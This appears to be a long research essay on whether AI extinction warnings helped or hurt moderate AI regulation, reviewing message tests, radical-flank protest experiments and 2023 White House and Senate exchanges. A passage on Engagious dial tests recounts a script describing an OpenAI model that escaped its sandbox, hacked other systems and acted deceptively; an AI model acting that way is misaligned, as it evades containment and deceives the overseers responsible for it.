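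State committees study local services and employers, so they may be less likely than other bodies to discuss extinction. National governments paid it more attention. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects connected to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. This is the clearest sign that extinction drew attention away from present harms, although the organisers said they wanted an international meeting to focus on global dangers and thought other bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that dealt at length with discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers' jobs. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights.

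According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. Its members evidently thought distraction was a real danger, though they were still paying attention to present harms themselves.

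The claim about money is the hardest to check. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that longtermism and effective altruism, the schools of thought behind much of the work on extinction risk, receive "outsized resources". That may well be true, but work on present harms lost funding only if it would otherwise have received some of this money. Many of the donors were interested in extinction from the start and might have spent the money on pandemics or nuclear war instead.

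Organisations that work on present harms continued to receive grants after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years and Gebru's institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023, it gave the League another $1.33 million over three years and the institute another $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work of this kind. The warnings may have helped by making AI seem urgent to foundation boards, or the grants might have been larger without them.

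## Tests that rank or rate campaign messages

Extinction warnings may not reduce concern about present harms, but a campaign has limited airtime and might do better to use it on jobs than on extinction. Campaigners therefore test messages before spending money on them. Several organisations tested AI messages in 2025 and 2026, and extinction came last in two tests that compared it with other harms.

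Most of these tests measure which of several messages people prefer. A ranking can't show whether a message makes people more likely to support a reporting rule than they would have been without any message, which is what someone trying to pass the rule needs to know.

### Eighteen messages on 15 screens

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the best-known of these tests for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. Co-authors came from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and Blue State, a campaign agency. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The messages were similar in length but used different tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story.

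The researchers used MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst item from a small set. Each person saw 15 screens with four randomly chosen messages on each, and picked the most and least compelling. That makes 60 places for 18 messages, so each message appeared about 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times in all. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown.

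A message that people picked as best 700 times and as worst 1,200 times would score (700 − 1,200)/3,540, or about −0.14. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and as worst equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three about children also did well and had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people tended to pick those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest overall. In the results section, it ranks last or second to last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the description in the paper's abstract of the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is slightly too strong.

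Chance is not the main worry. If people pick a message as best a quarter of the time and as worst a quarter of the time, the margin of error on its score is about

1.96 × √(0.5/3,540) ≈ 0.02.

The true margin of error is somewhat larger, because one person's choices resemble each other and the researchers weighted the sample, but the test could still detect small differences between messages.

Differences between themes are less certain because each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could change a theme's average a lot. People disliked the mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," which sharply lowered that theme's average. Without it, the average was zero. A different writer might also have produced three better messages about extinction, or three worse ones about jobs.

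Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* makes a similar point about political advertising. Swayable, which tests adverts, calculated the average performance of each issue in the congressional and advocacy campaigns it worked on in 2025, but said such averages were not particularly useful. It thought they mostly reflected the quality of the adverts, since the best tenth could persuade people on any issue. Swayable earns money when campaigns test more adverts, so it has a reason to say this, but the objection also applies to Seismic's test. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than tactic, but listed the small number of messages as a limitation.

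### What last place means

MaxDiff makes people choose a best and a worst message on every screen, even if they find all four compelling. The scores therefore balance out around zero and some must be negative, so a negative score doesn't mean that a message put people off.

Suppose that 60% of people who read nothing support a reporting rule, and that people find a message more compelling the more it raises their support. The table gives two invented sets of results:

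| What people read | Support in case A | Support in case B | MaxDiff rank in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | Not ranked |
| Message about jobs | 70% | 61% | 1 |
| Message about children | 68% | 59% | 2 |
| Message about extinction | 65% | 54% | 3 |

The extinction message raises support by five points in case A and lowers it by six in case B. MaxDiff gives the same ranking in both cases, so detecting the difference requires a comparison with the group that read nothing.

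Case A is at least plausible. In a pilot study by Wilson, who advocates more public outreach on AI, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterward, 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal AI regulation. Self-reports like these probably overstate the change, but these show no sign of case B.

For a campaign placing one advert, the ranking is useful in either case, since a message about jobs is the best choice. It is less useful for judging the op-ed, because Seismic did not test the effect of saying nothing. If Yudkowsky had not written about extinction, he would most likely have written nothing, rather than a piece about chatbots and children.

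A message with a low average score can also be very compelling to a few people. A campaign group recruits from the small share of people who will give up their weekends, and the message that most people rank last may be the one that persuades them to join. The average matters more for a petition or an election advert.

A high rank also does not show that people will act. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact their representative, but their focus group participants rarely connected their fears about work with politics, and often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. The top-ranked theme may therefore be rather poor at getting people to write to a senator.

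### Have extinction warnings failed to mobilise the public?

Besides presenting their ranking, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that attempts to mobilise people around existential risk have failed so far, and that trying to build a popular movement around catastrophic risks may be counterproductive. They support this partly with Google search data.

Between August 2021 and September 2025, worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Britain's AI safety summit that November had little effect on them. They rose again in August 2025, but searches for "AI suicide" rose far more, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Earlier peaks for "AI suicide" followed coverage of the deaths of a Belgian man and of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. The researchers conclude that the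 suicides interested the public much more than the safety movement's big events did.

But people often use Google to find a story they have just heard about. Someone who types "AI suicide" may want to know what happened to a boy in California and have no opinion on chatbot laws. Someone worried about extinction might search for "superintelligence", or not search at all. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict mobilisation. They suggest tracking donations to campaign groups and their membership instead, which would be much better evidence.

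By contrast, the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys suggest that awareness has grown. The share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction more than doubled between April 2024 and August 2026. Some of that increase probably happened while few people were searching for "AI extinction", so searches seem to be a poor guide to what people have heard of. Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly reply that awareness isn't mobilisation. But their paper appeared in November 2025, and it would be harder now to claim that extinction warnings don't reach people.

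The rest of their argument comes from psychology. They suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth, and that people remember information better when it relates to their own lives (the self-reference effect). All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and the researchers say they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them explains reactions to AI warnings.

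Their own ranking only partly fits these explanations. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than those about inequality or mental health. The self-reference effect would predict a strong response to personal subjects like jobs and children, but people without children ranked the children theme second. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to both jobs and children, although many of them must have retired. Perhaps people respond more to dangers they can picture happening to someone.

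The researchers instead propose something close to a moderate programme. They argue that public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, and liability and transparency rules, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that legislators might stop at parental controls or age limits. A message about children could therefore win the ranking and lead to a law that does nothing about the most powerful models. To test this, a researcher would have to ask people which measures they support after reading each message.

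Seismic Foundation had recommended much the same strategy before it ran the test. In its July 2025 press release for *On the Razor's Edge*, it said the public was ready to mobilise because AI affected children, relationships, jobs and mental health. This makes an independent check more valuable, though it is no reason to distrust the ranking. Social Change Lab's randomised trial in Britain is a partial check, and existential risk came last there too. Social Change Lab also has an interest, because it raises money for this kind of research. In its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it asked for $52,750 to run message experiments in the United States and Britain.

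### Conservatives and liberals with dials

A dial test records how people react to each sentence of a script as they hear it. On 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran online focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who heard a script in favour of AI safety rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) sets out six measures that the script proposed:

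- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI laboratories report worrying incidents.
- Companies have a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis.
- The United States imposes stronger export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over datacentres.

None of these six measures would stop AI development, and testing and incident reporting are moderate in the usual sense. In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

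The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to raise concern about AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, which suggests that warnings from company bosses may not persuade conservatives. Musk might have been expected to do better with them than the other two, but Engagious did not test the three separately.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with a plain account of the attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. In July, they had dismissed talk of catastrophe as conjecture, but now found it plausible. They compared the incident with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

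Engagious credits the Hugging Face account with a sizeable effect, which seems likely, but it had also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Engagious also added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes, or differences between the participants, could have made the August groups more receptive.

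For moderates, the July groups may be more informative. Conservatives found the warnings of catastrophe unconvincing but still supported the measures presented with them, which suggests that an implausible warning does not always discredit the proposals it accompanies. However, the participants had first heard about familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children. No group heard the measures without the warnings, so the warnings may still have reduced support. The script also did not include a call for a shutdown.

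In August, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. As in July, they preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently.

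These findings cannot show what share of the country holds any of these views. Focus groups are small, participants influence one another, and Engagious recruited by ideology, which left out people in the middle. Even if 20 conservative men were a random sample and 70% of them backed a measure, the margin of error would be about 20 points. Dial tests are better at finding the sentence at which an audience stops believing the speaker, and Engagious seems to have found that sentence in July.

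Engagious doesn't say who paid for the tests. The client probably favours regulation, since the firm presents its main finding as a compelling case for "safety guardrails". Engagious normally works for clients with a position to promote. It promises on its website to test and refine clients' messages, and quotes a manager at an insurance trade body who relies on it to present policy positions persuasively.

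### Who writes the other side's lines

Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script arguing against regulation. Participants did not believe its promises of miraculous progress in health, food and the economy, and were unimpressed by the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. But Engagious wrote both scripts, and its client, which wants regulation, had little reason to pay for a strong case against it. A script about losing the race to China might have worked better on the conservative men who raised that worry themselves.

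The same problem affects a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* reports that the Institute tested pro-safety statements against pro-innovation ones with 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. The pro-safety side won every question by between five and seven to one. Margins that wide suggest the pro-innovation statements were weak, though the public leans towards safety in most polls.

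*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, tested a statement by a real opponent. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, has written that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation. Among American voters, 32% agreed with his statement and 31% disagreed, a far closer result than in the Future of Life Institute's poll, even though Andreessen's claim is about as strong as an optimist's can be. The statements with the highest net agreement were criticisms of AI for harming working people and enriching a powerful elite. The Institute for Family Studies is a conservative think tank that worries about technology's effects on family life, so these results favoured its position. They also suggest that people on the right can be hostile to AI for reasons other than extinction.

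Companies presumably test their messages, but they have little reason to publish the results. The consultancy Teneo, which advises large businesses, published something similar in *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a guide to winning the argument about AI in Britain. Teneo questioned the public, members of Parliament and technology professionals in early 2026 and concluded that the industry misreads a divided public. Its clients want to know how to win people over to AI, so Teneo has good reason to tell them where their current arguments fail.

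### Messages that elect Democrats

Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, measured changes in support rather than preferences. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools experiments on more than 1,000 short videos, run between January 2025 and March 2026, and estimates how much each video increased support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI did better than videos on other topics. Swayable's objection applies because this compares topics, but more than 1,000 videos is a much firmer basis than 18 messages.

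The report's example of a "populist" script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, accuses large corporations of wanting to keep all the profits, and promises a guaranteed new job, health care and housing to people whose work AI takes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the 75% figure has no credible empirical basis. Mainstream economic forecasts are indeed far lower. So an advert can make an extreme claim without mentioning extinction, and a persuasion test won't show whether the claim is true.

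ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying a balanced result, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. This complaint is weaker, since both results are on the same slide. The slide also shows that 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society when the question let people say they were unsure.

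In Blue Rose's March 2026 survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about such a loss for any reason. Neither side mentions this discrepancy. As in YouGov's 2023 questions about extinction, naming AI as the cause seems to raise concern, so the jobs theme may be popular partly because of how the question was worded.

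The outcome Blue Rose measured is also a poor guide for anyone promoting a moderate policy. A reporting rule may need Republican votes, and an advert that wins voters for Democrats by attacking billionaires could make the rule harder to pass. Elmore fears that AI risk will become one party's cause, and messages about jobs can make it one as easily as messages about extinction. Salience may matter more than persuasion here, since Blue Rose ranks AI only 29th of 39 issues by importance, although AI rose more than any other issue over the previous year.

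### Does doom make regulation seem pointless?

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to talk about social problems, makes the strongest claim that frightening messages harm moderate policy. Its *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) describes two stories that dominate public discussion, one in which AI is inevitable progress and another, "techno-dystopia", in which AI is an autonomous force that threatens humanity, jobs and social life. The Institute considers both unproductive because they hide the fact that people build AI and decide how to use it. It argues that people who don't understand this struggle to see regulation as necessary and legitimate.

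This differs from association because no one needs to find the speaker ridiculous. A listener might believe every word and conclude that nothing can be done. The FrameWorks Institute began testing alternative ways of describing AI in December 2022, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It wants advocates for education, health, housing and labour to describe AI in the same way, and a story about machines killing everyone doesn't help those advocates much.

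Roniger's experiment counts against a strong version of the claim, because her fearful article raised support for a federal agency. It fits a weaker version, because her hopeful article gave readers more confidence that regulation would work.

FrameWorks and Seismic both advise against leading with the end of humanity, but they disagree about jobs. FrameWorks includes threats to jobs and social life in the story it considers unproductive, while jobs was the best theme in Seismic's test. Seismic measured only whether people found a message compelling, and a compelling message about job losses may still leave them thinking of AI as a force of nature.

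The wording of a policy demand may matter as much as the reasons given for it. Safe to Say, which drafts messages for AI campaigners, claims that a single word can reduce support by 9 to 20 points and recommends asking for "standards". It is unclear about whether the harmful word is "ban" or "regulation". If it is "ban", the claim would support moderates who avoid maximalist demands. The evidence comes from climate campaigning, and Safe to Say screens its AI messages on 17 simulated audiences rather than on people.

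## Experiments on radical and moderate groups in other movements

Social scientists have tested whether showing people a radical group changes their opinion of a moderate one, mostly in the climate and animal rights movements. Advocates who think radicals help moderates usually cite this work. The tests of AI messages compared reasons for worrying about AI and did not test this effect.

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a news site about protest. Social Change Lab reports that he concluded the rise of more radical black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP, without a white backlash.

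Donation records can't show whether radical activism increased support for moderates or resulted from it. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that some activists may turn radical because moderates are already winning the public's attention. They ran two experiments to avoid this problem.

### Two experiments with invented groups

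Participants read about and rated two groups, one after the other. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group's agenda was moderate or radical and whether its tactics were peaceful or radical. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. One group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat lorries and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The other group, the moderate one, held demonstrations about the treatment of farm animals.

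The second experiment was preregistered and had 1,656 participants. Depending on the condition, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either organised marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The moderate group lobbied governments and taught the public about global warming.

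When one group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. In the climate experiment, people also became more willing to sign the moderates' petitions or attend their events. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

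Simpson and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect. The moderates' tactics seemed less radical next to those of stone-throwers, so people identified with the moderates more and supported them more. The researchers measured these reactions but did not vary them, so their explanation has the same weakness as Roniger's account of fear and credibility. People also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which the researchers acknowledge favours contrast. With a longer gap, a bad impression of the radicals might have spread to the moderates.

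The radical groups themselves lost support. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered their rating by about one point on a seven-point scale, and a radical agenda lowered it by nearly two.

### Tactics or agenda

Yudkowsky's op-ed was an agenda stated in print. He blocked no roads and damaged no property, so the effect of radical tactics says little about him unless a radical agenda works the same way. Average support for the moderate group in each version of the experiments was:

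| First group's tactics | First group's agenda | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Peaceful | Radical | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Averaged over both kinds of tactics, support for the moderates was 0.04 points higher with a radical agenda in the first experiment and 0.5 points higher in the second, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Participants had noticed the agenda, since they rated it as much more radical than the moderate one. Simpson and colleagues conclude that a radical group's tactics affect support for moderates but its agenda does not. They suspect that the public trusts actions more than words because a group can word its mission statement to look good.

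A group with peaceful tactics and a radical agenda is the closest match to the op-ed. Compared with a group that was moderate in both respects, it raised support for the moderates by 0.22 points in the first experiment and 1.75 in the second. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the climate result is

1.75 ± 1.96 × √((28.6² + 27.0²)/414) ≈ 1.8 ± 3.8 points,

where 28.6 and 27.0 are the standard deviations and 414 is the number of people who read each version. The true effect could be a loss of two points, or a gain as large as the one from radical tactics. The experiments therefore provide no good evidence that a radical agenda helps moderates, but they don't rule it out.

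Radical tactics were also a stronger treatment than the radical agenda in the climate experiment, raising the first group's perceived radicalness by 46 points out of 100, compared with 26 for the agenda. A 15-year phase-out already seemed fairly radical to many people. A global shutdown of AI training differs much more from a reporting rule, so the contrast might be stronger. The moderates in these experiments also did not ask for a specific law that people could compare with the radicals' demand.

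The op-ed is also hard to classify as purely a radical agenda. The animal rights experiment counted advocating violence as a tactic, and *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as one. Yudkowsky wanted governments, not activists, to use force, but someone who had seen only the Vice headline might not have made that distinction.

Elmore's example from animal advocacy is about tactics, since Direct Action Everywhere breaks into farms. The evidence is weakest for groups like PauseAI, which makes a radical demand but holds legal protests.

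### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new fossil fuel licences, blocked the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

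Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) gives a larger increase, from 50.4% to 53.7%, but those figures come from a single question about the charity's goals. The Fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in reporting the larger increase.

The rise alone is weak evidence, because the COP27 climate summit began on 6 November and was in the news throughout. Almost everyone in Britain had also heard of Just Stop Oil (87% before the protests and 92% afterwards), so the researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. They instead looked at changes in individual people's answers and found that those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09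 points more support on a seven-point scale.

This link would account for about a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so its contribution would be 0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points. The rest presumably came from other causes, possibly COP27.

Even the 0.02 points may not be an effect of the protests, because the study did not randomly assign people to hear about them. Surveying the same people twice controls for lasting differences between them, such as age or politics, but not for differences in what they did during those two weeks. Someone who started reading more about campaigners might have learned about Just Stop Oil and come to like Friends of the Earth, without either change causing the other.

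Social Change Lab replies that if a general interest in climate explained the result, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil would have gone with greater support for climate policies, and it did not. This reasonably answers the objection about COP27, but a narrower interest in campaign groups could still explain the data. The survey also asked about both groups together, which Social Change Lab admits may have made the difference between them look larger.

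### Where extreme protest backfired

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compares a control condition with four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme protests.

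A more moderate climate group did not benefit from the contrast. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each condition had about 1,600 people, enough for a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the moderates say about the radicals. *They're going too far* describes an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people in which a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the moderates in the American experiments said nothing about the radicals and still gained support.

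Smaller studies are also inconsistent. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about protests. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in their British experiment (485 people), but in the American one (455 people) it only reduced support for the radicals.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which extreme protest reduced support for the movement that used it. In five, it also reduced support for the movement's central cause. Willer and Feinberg also worked on the experiments that found a benefit for moderates. The findings are compatible because a moderate group can gain supporters while its cause loses some.

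The historical record is worse for violent movements. Simpson and colleagues cite Omar Wasow's 2020 study of black protest, public opinion and voting in the 1960s as part of the evidence that radical tactics reduce support for a group. Elections are a harsher test than surveys because voters usually can't support a movement's moderates without also supporting its radicals. But a 2015 study by Chenoweth and Schock of armed groups operating alongside nonviolent campaigns found no clear effect in either direction. In a review summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen found effects in both directions and considered a negative one more likely when violence is involved. The AI campaigns of 2023 were not violent, so this research is more a warning about what they could become than evidence about the op-ed.

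In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about the moderate group Fridays for Future and the road-blocking group Last Generation. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Comments were also more favourable at left-leaning outlets, but less favourable at right-leaning ones. The gains did not persist over longer periods. People who comment on news sites are hardly typical of the public, but a national average could easily hide this split.

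### The group, the policy and the cause

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three outcomes as one. People can come to prefer the moderate group, become more willing to back a policy, or care more about the underlying problem, and one need not lead to another. Three of the studies measured at least two of these:

| Study | Moderate group | Policy | Wider cause or movement |
|---|---|---|---|
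| Simpson and colleagues | Gained support | No loss of support for climate policies | No loss on other measures of concern |
| Social Change Lab | Gained support | No clear link with awareness of the protests | Not studied |
| French experiment | No gain | Lost support | Fewer willing to join |

The best evidence for a positive effect concerns the popularity of groups. Elmore's argument depends on an effect on policy, because a legislature votes on a reporting rule, not on the organisation that proposed it. For policy, the results range from no effect to a negative one. A more popular group may eventually win better policies, but none of these studies ran long enough to test this.

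The policies in the British survey were also close to the radicals' own demands. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* includes two questions about ending exploration for new fossil fuels and ending new licences, and a third about paying for home insulation. A milder measure that the radicals considered inadequate might have done better.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) separates opinion about a demand from opinion about the people making it. Only 16% of the British public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, yet worry about climate change stayed high throughout its campaign. Support for a ban on new licences fell in mid-2023 but had recovered by February 2025. The researchers attribute the dip mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because the shift was among Conservative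 voters.

Several other studies find that people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) found that Germans disliked mass obstruction but supported the activists' demands as much as before. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies in which blockades and spray paint damaged the activists' reputation, with no sign of harm to the wider movement. Those studies had only 178 and 511 participants, so they could have missed losses that the French experiment was large enough to detect.

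People are also poor judges of their own reactions. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruptive protests reduced their support for climate action, and 13% said the protests increased it. But reminding some respondents of such protests did not shift their beliefs about climate change. Someone who says a maximalist op-ed put them off regulating AI may likewise be expressing dislike of the op-ed rather than a change in their views on regulation.

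### Would the effect carry over to AI in 2023?

No published radical flank experiment appears to have used PauseAI, the more confrontational StopAI or any other AI organisation. Any claim about the op-ed therefore depends on how closely AI in 2023 resembled the movements researchers have studied.

A positive effect requires people to know the moderates exist. Friends of the Earth was a national charity that half the British public already supported, but in the spring of 2023 most Americans had probably never heard of any organisation that campaigned for testing or licensing AI. The radicals were obscure as well. PauseAI says it has had only about $600,000 since it started in 2023.

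Fame isn't strictly necessary, because Simpson and colleagues invented their groups and described both to every participant. A news article that described the op-ed alongside a moderate proposal could have given readers the same comparison. But the proposal most likely to appear beside the op-ed was the letter's six-month pause, so any benefit from contrast would have gone mainly to the pause rather than to a moderate measure.

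People also have to see the two sides as separate. Yudkowsky's refusal to sign the letter showed attentive readers a clear difference, though Soares's signature blurred it. In Austria, the moderates had to distance themselves from the radicals, whereas Yudkowsky, on the radical side, distanced himself from the letter by calling it too weak. No experiment has tested whether distancing by the radical side works as well.

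Opponents can deliberately blur the difference between radicals and moderates. Grant Shapps, Britain's energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" while attacking its plan to ban new licences. Most voters knew too little to judge the comparison. In a small survey by Berglund and colleagues in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 could say roughly what it wanted. Yudkowsky had far less publicity, so the public probably knew even less about how his demands differed from everyone else's. Whether officials could tell the groups apart is a separate question.

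Even under favourable conditions, the op-ed would have had a tiny effect on national opinion. If it reached one adult in twenty, as in the earlier example, and raised their support for moderate AI groups by 3.8 points out of 100, as stone-throwing did for moderate groups in the climate experiment, average support among all adults would have risen by about 0.2 points.

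## What policymakers and advocates remember

A reporting rule needs the votes and signatures of a few hundred officials, whatever the public thought of the op-ed. Pollsters rarely survey these officials, so most of the evidence about them is what they said in public at the time, or what they and the people who lobbied them said later. This section starts with the 2023 transcripts because nobody could revise them later to fit how the debate turned out.

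### Laughter at the White House

The op-ed reached the White House within a day. On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News told Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she answered that the pause letter raised challenges the administration had already addressed in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the government a single approach to AI.

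Doocy then quoted an expert from MIRI as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. Doocy said it sounded crazy, but asked whether it was. Jean-Pierre went back to the comprehensive process, which she mentioned twice before the quotation and three times after it. She said the administration was taking the subject very seriously, and thanked him for the drama. The next question was about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just arrested, and the reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

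Some people close to power evidently found the op-ed funny, or at least found it funny when Doocy read it aloud. Harm to moderate measures is harder to find in the exchange, because Jean-Pierre gave much the same answer to the letter and to the op-ed. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* noted that she did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI, but she had already avoided that question before the laughter.

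There is slight evidence, though, that people associated the op-ed with the letter. When Doocy quoted the op-ed, Jean-Pierre replied that the White House had "seen the letter". She may have been returning to his first question, but her reply conflated Yudkowsky's claim with the letter he refused to sign. The Independent did something similar when it mentioned "the letter from the institute" shortly after naming MIRI, which had not written it.

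Five days later, Jean-Pierre announced that Biden would hold a meeting on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) for 4 April, Biden believed companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them, and would again ask Congress for a privacy law. The laughter had not made AI too embarrassing for a president to discuss, though the meeting may have been scheduled before the op-ed came out, and a privacy law has little to do with extinction.

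### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Seven weeks after the op-ed, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who had signed the pause letter. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that the chairman, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had in mind job losses, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

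Altman went along with this and talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that the technology could go "quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, although he signed a statement about it two weeks later.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, was blunter. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that Congress might rush to regulate it anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone. He then asked each of them for two or three specific reforms:

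- Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable models, tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent audits.
- Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's, an agency with the power to recall products, and money for safety research.
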